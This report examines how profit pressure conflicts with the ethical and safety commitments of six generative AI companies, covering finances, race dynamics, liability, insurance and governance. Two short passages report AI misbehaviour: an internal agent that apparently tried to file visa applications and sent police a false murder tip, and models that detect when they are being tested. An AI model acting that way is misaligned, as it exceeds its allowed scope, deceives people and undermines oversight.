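# Profit and ethical commitments at generative AI companies: how the two conflict and how the public is harmed

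## Who the companies are, what they promised and what they must earn

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Engineers build a statistical system, called a model, by training it on huge collections of existing material, most of which other people made. The model can then hold a conversation or carry out a task. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Few companies can afford to build them, and those companies have publicly promised to do so responsibly. They have also raised and spent sums that only fast commercial growth can repay. Critics argue that the companies tend to put profit first when it conflicts with their promises, and that this harms the public.

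Six American companies are central to this report. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, launched the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and has since changed its legal form. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, makes the chatbot Claude and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Google, owned by Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has an AI product called Muse. Microsoft sells AI under the name Copilot and was OpenAI's main early backer. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now part of SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company.

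### Four kinds of commitment

A commitment is a company's public promise about how it will behave, whether in a charter, policy, contract or pledge to a government. The broadest are founding charters and missions. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its primary duty is to humanity, and promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building human-level AI first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells stock to the American public, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

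Ethical principles are more concrete and cover what a company will build and what it will let customers do. Google published principles in 2018 that listed uses it would not pursue, and Microsoft has long had its own, under headings such as fairness, privacy and accountability. Rules that forbid customers to use a model for certain purposes also belong in this category.

Each company has also published a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and the other five companies followed. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

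The last kind of promise is made to governments. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and two other companies promised the White House, among other things, to have outsiders test their systems before release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all six companies and ten others agreed to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model if they could not bring its risks below their own limits. Both sets of pledges were voluntary.

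A promise's precision matters more than its grandeur. A company can justify almost any decision under a mission to benefit humanity, since someone can always argue that the product helps, but an outsider can check a promise to run a specific test before launch.

### What the companies earn, spend and owe

OpenAI is a private company, so most of what the public knows about its finances comes from leaks. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reports a loss of about $38.5 billion, based on audited accounts that he says the Financial Times verified. TechSpot's $21 billion is probably the operating loss, since it equals $34 billion in spending minus $13 billion in revenue. The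 remaining $17.5 billion or so in Zitron's figure would then be other charges.

OpenAI's growth has since picked up, but its losses have also grown. According to press reports collected by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, revenue rose almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026 from the quarter before, while the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The margin improved from -150% to -109%, which means the company spent about $2.09 for each dollar it took in, down from $2.50, but it still needed more cash than before.

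A company that spends more than it earns covers the difference with money from investors or lenders, who provide it based on what they expect the company to earn later. If growth slows, the next investors offer less for the same stake or don't invest at all. With less cash, the company rents fewer chips, trains weaker models and loses customers to a rival, which slows growth again. A company in this position must keep growing to stay in business, so any decision that would slow growth, such as delaying a launch or making a product less compelling, puts its next round of funding at risk.

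OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 even if revenue triples to about $105 billion, according to reports gathered by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. In early December it was still trying to close a scaled-back funding round of $20 billion and had given investors more time. At the rate expected for 2027, $20 billion would last six months. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

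More users do not by themselves close the gap. Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, that a search costs Google next to nothing, while every chatbot answer uses costly computing. Free users therefore add to the losses until the company finds a way to charge them or earn from their attention.

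Anthropic's position is different, and better documented because it had to publish accounts to sell shares. Revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the amended filing that the company slipped from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a larger net loss of $104 billion for nine months, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment, not money spent. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and notes that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

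Anthropic is under pressure because it has committed to spend $895.4 billion, most of it on computing, with $70 billion due within twelve months. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year. It can pay, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit at the end of September and then raised more than $100 billion by selling shares. But it has ordered computing for a company many times its present size, so it has to grow to that size.

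The other four can draw on older or separate businesses. Sales at Google's cloud division doubled in a year on demand for AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*), but Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, was minus $9.1 billion for the quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Meta's operating margin halved in a year, from 40% to 20% (Meta, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the industry's spending on buildings and equipment, lists 2026 forecasts of $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled in a quarter to $7.56 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), but that includes revenue from leasing computing power to Anthropic and Google,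 so it is a poor measure of how Grok itself is doing.

Results for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars, show how unequal the five companies with comparable figures are:

| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 10.0 | -13.5, including stock-based pay | Dina, citing the Financial Times |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | -0.6 | Nolan, from the company's filing |
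| Alphabet | 127.6 | 40.6 | Xinhua, from the earnings report |
| Meta | 64.6 | 13.0 | Meta |
| SpaceX | 14.6 | 2.8 | Gerut, from the earnings report |

The top two rows are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Still, the table gives some reason to expect the companies to behave differently. Alphabet could delay a product by a year and survive comfortably, though its shareholders would object. OpenAI probably could not, unless investors agreed to pay for the delay.

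### The criticism, and the companies' answer

Former staff and rivals have accused these firms of putting profit ahead of ethics, and regulators have begun to ask questions. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI partly because he thought it gave too little attention to safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, said when he resigned in 2024 that safety had taken second place to products. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others to explain, among other things, how they make money from people's use of companion chatbots. Anthropic, which stood to gain from the comparison, ran a Super Bowl commercial attacking OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

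Researchers and campaigners tend to ask who is harmed. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic treats job losses, rogue systems and catastrophe as costs to its shareholders and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. With the charity Oxfam, he has assembled a register of 103 AI risks, sorted partly by who was harmed. Some of his examples fit poorly. The fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands, for instance, had nothing to do with Anthropic. A prospectus is also meant to inform investors, so Anthropic's focus on them is unsurprising. He makes a better point when he argues that a PBC also owes the public an account of itself, and that Anthropic's account should report results rather than effort.

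Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing, in order to look like a normal company to investors. This is one reader's interpretation, but if he is right, the need for capital can affect how a company talks about its promises before it affects whether the company keeps them.

The companies do not deny the pressure. "The pressure to survive economically, while also keeping our values, is just incredible," Amodei said in the interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He has also said that if Anthropic does not compete, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". The companies, Anthropic most explicitly, argue that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one firm builds it. Firms at the frontier, they say, can study the most capable models, set an example for the rest and be heard by governments. Staying at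 the frontier costs a great deal of money, and only customers and investors have enough of it. The companies conclude that commercial success is a means of keeping their promise, and that a scrupulous company that went bankrupt would leave the field to less scrupulous ones.

This argument has considerable merit, because a company with no models and no customers has little say over how others build their models. But it has two weaknesses. First, every competitor can make it at once, each naming the others as the reason it cannot slow down, and then all of them go faster than any would choose alone. Second, if survival justifies one concession, it will justify the next, unless the company has said beforehand what it would refuse to do for money and then does refuse. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the company's record of particular decisions.

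### How to judge a particular decision

A charge that a company put profit before its commitments has four parts, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Was there a commitment, and did it apply to the case?
2. Did a decision depart from it?
3. Is a commercial motive documented?
4. Did harm follow, and to whom?

Doing harm and breaking a promise are different faults, and a company can commit either one without the other, though both may deserve criticism. If a company rewrites a rule before doing something the old version prohibited, the rewrite is the decision to examine. Motive is usually the hardest part to establish. Nearly everything a company does affects its finances in some way, so a decision's profitability does not show that the company made it for profit. Internal messages, testimony and the targets that managers set for their staff are much better evidence.

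The evidence comes in four grades. A claim is admitted when the company has conceded it, as Anthropic did with its operating loss. It is found when a court or regulator has established it. It is reported when journalists or researchers have published it, as with nearly all of OpenAI's figures. It is alleged when someone has only asserted it in a complaint. An admission must go against the company's interest to count for much. Amodei's remark about commercial pressure meets that test, but his claim in the same interview that Anthropic does more for safety than other companies does not.

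Findings can also conflict, as they did in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case is easier to judge on the four questions. Anthropic had set a limit and kept to it, although it had a commercial motive to give way, since it told investors that the dispute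 could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. A reputation for firmness may bring in other customers, but a company that cared only about short-term profit would have accepted the government's terms.

A harmful decision may also have nothing to do with greed. Engineers make mistakes. Sometimes a company does not know how a product affects people because nobody has measured it yet, although a company that avoids measuring cannot use that excuse for long. Informed people also disagree in good faith, for instance over whether publishing a model for anyone to download makes the world safer or more dangerous. From outside, all of these can look like a choice for profit, because the injuries and the revenue are the same. Telling them apart requires establishing what the company knew when it decided and what it did once it knew more. If it learned of the harm and carried on, and its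 own records give revenue as the reason, error no longer explains the decision.

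## Why a decision that pays the company can cost the public more

A company weighs the revenue it expects from a decision against the costs it expects to pay. When part of the cost falls on other people, a decision can be profitable and still do more harm than good. Economists call such a cost an externality. When a factory pollutes a river, for example, the towns downstream have to pay to clean the water. The cleanup doesn't reduce the factory's profit, even if its owners care about the towns.

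Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that began at a government summit in 2023. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace. One of their examples is software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The company and its customer both benefit, while the person shown, who had no part in the transaction, suffers the distress and social harm.

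Customers often can't protect even themselves, because they know much less about the product than its developer. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests. They keep much of this to themselves, partly for legitimate reasons such as security. Outsiders can't repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Published test scores are only a partial substitute. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a buyer couldn't have learned about the added errors by comparing scores.

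If buyers can't recognise a safer product, they won't pay more for it, and a company that spends money on safety can't earn it back. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviewed the theoretical literature on the economics of accidents and found that the less consumers can see of a product's safety, the further the maker's care tends to fall below the level that would be best for society. Better disclosure would help buyers, but it would do much less for someone depicted in an AI-generated image, because that person isn't choosing between products.

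### How a race makes caution expensive

Competition adds to the problem of externalities. A company that delays a release to test it may lose customers to a less cautious rival. This creates race dynamics, the pressure to cut precautions because a rival may launch first.

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100. If they launch together, each gets 50. If one launches first, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Testing costs a firm 3 and delays its launch, but prevents any harm. An untested launch causes 40 in harm, of which the firm pays 5.

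| | Firm B tests | Firm B ships untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm A tests | A earns 47, B earns 47, no harm | A earns 27, B earns 65, 35 of harm unpaid |
| Firm A ships untested | A earns 65, B earns 27, 35 of harm unpaid | A earns 45, B earns 45, 70 of harm unpaid |

If B tests, A earns 47 by testing and 65 by shipping. If B ships, A earns 27 by testing and 45 by shipping. Either way, A earns 18 more by shipping. The same is true for B, so both ship. Each earns 45, which is 2 less than if both had tested, and other people suffer 70 of harm. Counting everyone, the outcome is 74 worse than if both had tested.

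A firm gains 18 by shipping without testing, because it wins 20 in market share and saves 3 in testing costs, but pays 5 of the 40. Testing becomes the better choice once the firm has to pay more than 23 of the 40. If it has to pay 24 and its rival tests, it earns 46 by shipping untested and 47 by testing. If its rival ships untested, it earns 26 by doing the same and 27 by testing.

Without the race, a much smaller payment would be enough to make a firm test its product. If launching first brought no extra customers, a firm would spend 3 on testing to avoid paying 5. With these numbers, the harm occurs only when there is both an externality and a race. The more a firm gains by launching first, the more of the harm it must pay for before testing makes commercial sense.

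This also makes a voluntary promise to test fragile, because keeping it costs a firm 18 whatever the rival does. If the two firms signed an agreement to test, each would be 2 better off, but each could then gain 18 by cheating. The agreement might also conflict with antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the law restricts agreements between competitors that limit output, which a joint delay could resemble. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may discourage companies from cooperating, and Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to say what was allowed. Felstead proposes legal protection for joint testing, shared incident reports and similar projects. This protection would have to be narrow, because companies could also use safety as an excuse to keep prices up.

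### Racing towards a disaster that would hurt the racers too

In the example, firms ship because most of the harm falls on other people. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that a race to develop AI can reduce safety even when a disaster would also harm the developers.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers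 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Every team then picks the same safety level and wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it also adds ε of risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that expression is more than 1, they choose full safety.

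Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | μ | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
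| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more enmity between them. A higher μ, which means skill matters more relative to risk-taking, makes it safer. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. This isn't an argument against publishing safety test results, because the model deals with knowledge of the teams' capabilities and includes no buyers.

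In commercial terms, enmity is what a company loses if a rival wins, and OpenAI has more to lose than Alphabet. That suggests the financially weaker company would cut more corners, but every team in the model has the same enmity, so the inference can't be tested there. The model also has a single finish line and a single winner, so it fits a race for a decisive technology better than the present market, where companies release new AI models every few months and share the customers.

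There is little evidence about how real people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player 1 step forward and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference.

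In a further, unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players weren't executives, and their risks affected only themselves. Still, the finding about opponents is a reason to take seriously the companies' complaint that they can't slow down alone.

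### Who pays for safety when one company builds on another's model

Much of the harm from AI products is more ordinary than a disaster, and there is often another business between the developer and the public. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models such a supply chain. One provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The chatbot saves them money, but may give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and then the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The companies move in this order:

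1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

A firm's cost per unit sold is *c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^β. Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, from the provider and the firm together, and *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model. The term *b*/*n*^β is the extra cost of accidents, which shrinks as *n* grows, at a rate set by β. If *b* is 8 and β is ½, the extra cost is 8 with one unit of data, 4 with four units and 2 with sixteen. Halving the extra cost takes four times as much data each time, so every company eventually reaches a point where more safety data would cost it more than it saves.

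The provider may reach that point too early. Its training makes the model safer for every firm, but the provider pays the full cost and receives only the share of the firms' gain that it can win in bargaining. Suppose the firms pay flat subscription fees, add some training of their own, and benefit in proportion to the square root of the amount of data the provider uses. A provider with half the bargaining power then invests a quarter of the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately and none wants to pay for a benefit its competitors share. As long as they add their own training, total safety doesn't fall, but they spend more on it than necessary. If they rely entirely on the provider, the product may be less safe.

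The competing firms, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms selling moderately similar services, a small cut in one firm's costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry as a whole, because much of its gain is its competitors' loss. Competition does not always help, however, because it also reduces profits and therefore the return on safety.

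A level of safety above the one that maximises industry profit may still be too low for the public, because the *b* in the formula includes only the accident costs that the firms pay. If a chatbot harms someone who never complains or sues, that harm adds nothing to *b*. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks, and in its main version the provider has no liability (a legal duty to pay for harm it causes) and suffers no loss of reputation. The model applies best to frequent, moderate errors for which a business customer gets the blame.

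### When safety is profitable

There is a good argument that the profit motive encourages companies to prevent errors of that kind. Customers leave a company with a bad reputation, injured people sue, and corporate buyers question a company closely before they sign. Cybersecurity developed in a similar way. As breaches became expensive, businesses began to pay for protection, and an industry grew up to sell it. By this argument, the firm in the invented example pays more than 23 of the 40 once it counts lost customers and legal costs.

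Whether this is true depends on who is harmed and how badly. Trout distinguishes harm to customers from harm to third parties, and small, frequent accidents from rare catastrophes. He works for an AI insurance company, but it did not fund his research. Market pressure works best when a company harms its own customers. If a coding assistant introduces faults into a bank's software, the bank will probably notice, trace the problem and move its business elsewhere. The argument largely holds for this type of harm, and companies that sell mainly to businesses have the strongest reason to be careful.

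This argument is less convincing for individual consumers, who rarely test a product or negotiate a contract. Reputation can partly make up for what they don't know, but Trout reports that it works less well as competition increases. Reputation also fails when a product pleases the people it harms, because satisfied customers don't leave.

The argument mostly fails for third parties. A woman shown in a fake sexual image can't punish the company by cancelling a subscription, because she doesn't have one. She can complain publicly or sue, and the company may change its product if enough people do, but by then the harm has happened. The argument is even weaker for catastrophes, which no company has enough reason of its own to prevent. They are too rare to give a company a track record, they could cost more than the company owns, and one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation.

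A company's finances also affect how much weight it gives to future lawsuits. Trout describes a theoretical model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm takes too little care if it is more likely to fail from poor sales than from legal claims. He also cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with thin margins. No study he cites tests this on AI companies, but OpenAI resembles the firm in the model more than Alphabet does because of its heavy losses.

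### Ways to move the cost back to the company

If a company pays for too little of the harm it causes, the most direct remedy is to make it pay more. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company was careless, which is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence. Strict liability removes this requirement. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares it to the rule for tiger owners. In many places, the owner must pay if the tiger hurts anyone, whatever precautions he took. The idea gained support in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal AI agents had tried to fill in visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder.

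American politicians have moved toward holding AI companies liable for harm, but they haven't settled the details. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. But there are few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes damage. Senators of both parties are pushing for makers and users to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

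The total amount of liability may matter more than how it is divided. Tsoy shows in an appendix that if a regulator only splits existing liability between the provider and the firms, safety stays the same, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. New liability can raise safety if more training would prevent the accidents. If it wouldn't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits, and investment in safety may fall with them.

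Strict liability also works only if victims discover the harm, trace it to the company and win their claims. In the invented example, a firm that had to pay the full 40 in half of all cases would expect to pay 20, and would still ship without testing. A firm with only 20 to lose would do the same, since victims can't collect more than it has. Kahn warns that strict liability might also restrict open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. The first effect is plausible because a developer that gives its model away has no revenue from which to pay damages and little control over how people use it. The second is plausible because a developer that must answer for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do their work itself.

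Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of a company that can't pay for the damage it causes. Imagine a company worth 100 that runs a 1% risk each year of causing 1,000 of damage. It can lose only its 100, so the risk costs it about 1 a year, and it has no reason to buy full cover. If the law required full cover, the company would pay a premium of about 10 a year, and if the insurer charged less for good precautions, the company would have a reason to take them. Insurers can also inspect a company, refuse to cover it or pay for safety research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

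Insurance can also make things worse, because a company may take less care if it knows someone else will pay. Trout acknowledges that some insurers have set prices too low to win business, or have encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. He therefore favours a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes, with a specialised insurer and a ban on firms insuring themselves through a subsidiary. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. But insurers have little experience from which to price an AI catastrophe, and if none of them sold the cover, requiring it would amount to a ban. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that many insurers seem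 to want less of this business.

Minimum safety standards apply before harm occurs, so they don't depend on a victim who can sue or a company that can pay. In the example, a rule requiring both firms to test would give each of them 47 instead of 45 and spare everyone else 70 of harm. A company can therefore sincerely ask for regulation of the whole industry while refusing to act alone. But the company would do even better if the rule bound only its rival, so the details of its proposals deserve scrutiny.

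The standard is hard to write. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release often fail to predict how an AI model will behave in use, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. Laws also take years to pass, while AI models change from month to month. In Tsoy's model, a standard below what companies already do has no effect, and one that is far too strict drives the provider out of the market. In an earlier model that Tsoy discusses, with one provider and one firm, weak rules could even reduce safety, since each company may leave the work to the other. National rules also have limited reach, because governments may hesitate to slow their own companies while other countries don't slow theirs.

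These remedies have different weaknesses, so one can work where another fails. Strict liability suits harms that a victim can trace and a company can afford to compensate. Compulsory insurance works better for losses too large for any one company to pay, if insurers can be persuaded to offer it. Standards are most useful where a reliable test exists and where money can't undo the damage, as with sexual images of children. None of the three works well for slow, widely shared harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read and see, because there is seldom a claimant, an insurable event or an agreed test.

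## Legal structures meant to put the mission ahead of investors

Liability, insurance and safety standards restrain a company from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to restrain themselves, by giving power over the company to people who don't profit from its shares. How much this restrains the companies depends on who appoints the directors, what duties the directors have and to whom, who can sue them, and who can change the arrangement.

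### The ordinary corporation and the PBC

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. The directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders. They can still spend money on safety, because courts rarely overrule an honest and informed business judgment, and directors can nearly always argue that caution is profitable in the long run. Their legal position is weaker if they admit that it isn't. In 2010 a Delaware court cancelled a measure that Craigslist's controlling owners had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. The owners wanted to protect the site's community-minded culture, but the judge would not accept a policy of openly choosing not to maximise value for shareholders.

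The public benefit corporation (PBC) form removes this difficulty. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs, and Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors have wide discretion, because a decision stands if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a result that some person of sound judgment could have approved. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders on how it has promoted the public benefit.

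Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. Together, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the price of Anthropic's November offering, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so any large pension fund could qualify. People injured by the product could not sue to enforce this duty unless they met the same ownership threshold. Shareholders can also vote to give up PBC status.

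The form's main weakness, which Anthropic concedes in its account of its own governance, is that it lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders" or give them a personal reason to care about the public. Both companies have therefore added to it.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders. Its directors chose their own successors and owed their duties to the charitable mission. If they strayed from it, the official with the clearest right to act was Delaware's attorney general, who represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

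Donations could not pay for the computing the laboratory wanted, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that offered investors and staff capped returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. Investors elected no directors, and the company advised them to view their investment in the spirit of a donation. Microsoft later invested more than $13 billion, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft had a claim to roughly 49% of the profits.

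On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, most likely for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days after the dismissal, Altman was on his way back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

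The crisis is much better evidence about who held power at OpenAI than about the board's motives. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody went to court to reverse them. They gave way because the staff could leave for Microsoft, and the board would then have been in charge of an empty company. Many of the staff also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. There is little evidence for the common account that investors defeated a board worried about safety. An independent review later found that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concern about AI safety. The board also explained itself badly, which would have lost it support whatever its motives.

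### The 2025 conversion and its conditions

OpenAI next proposed to end the nonprofit's supervisory role. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and after more than a year of review they accepted a different plan in October 2025. The for-profit company became a PBC, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. OpenAI announced that under this structure "the company's mission and commercial success advance together". The conditions the two officials imposed matter mostly in cases where that assumption is wrong.

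The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the fullest account of those conditions. The foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors as long as the foundation keeps the special shares that carry this power. The board can also remove directors, though this right is not exclusive, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent of management. The PBC needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell its main assets or create new shares that vote on directors.

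The conditions on safety and security go well beyond ordinary PBC law. When directors deal with those issues, they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions and halt the release of a model, even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives its papers.

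This is the strongest rule of its kind at any of the six companies. Its weak point is the boundary between commercial and safety matters, because some decisions, such as a launch date, are both. The company first decides which rule applies. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's safety framework the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee has to notice a problem and step in.

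The foundation's directors may also find it hard to be detached, because many of them sit on the PBC's board too. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that dual role "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Delaware required the foundation to have at least two directors who were not on the PBC's board within a year. Kolter already met that condition, and the foundation appointed a second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He attends the PBC's board as an observer without a vote. California requires the directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training in their duties, which the PBC's compliance officer helps to provide.

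CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics said the deal had many gaps. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the campaigner Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed within days, so it does little to counter his point.

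The two states are responsible for enforcement. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general made their consent depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court. In California, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission, or gives up its right to appoint directors. This is weaker than a veto, because an attorney general who disliked the change would have three weeks to study it, at the foundation's expense, and would then have to persuade a judge. Users and former employees have no rights under the memorandum.

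### What the nonprofit received

The conversion also removed the caps on investors' returns. In exchange, the foundation received about 26% of the PBC's shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. Whether that exchange was fair depends on how much the company comes to be worth.

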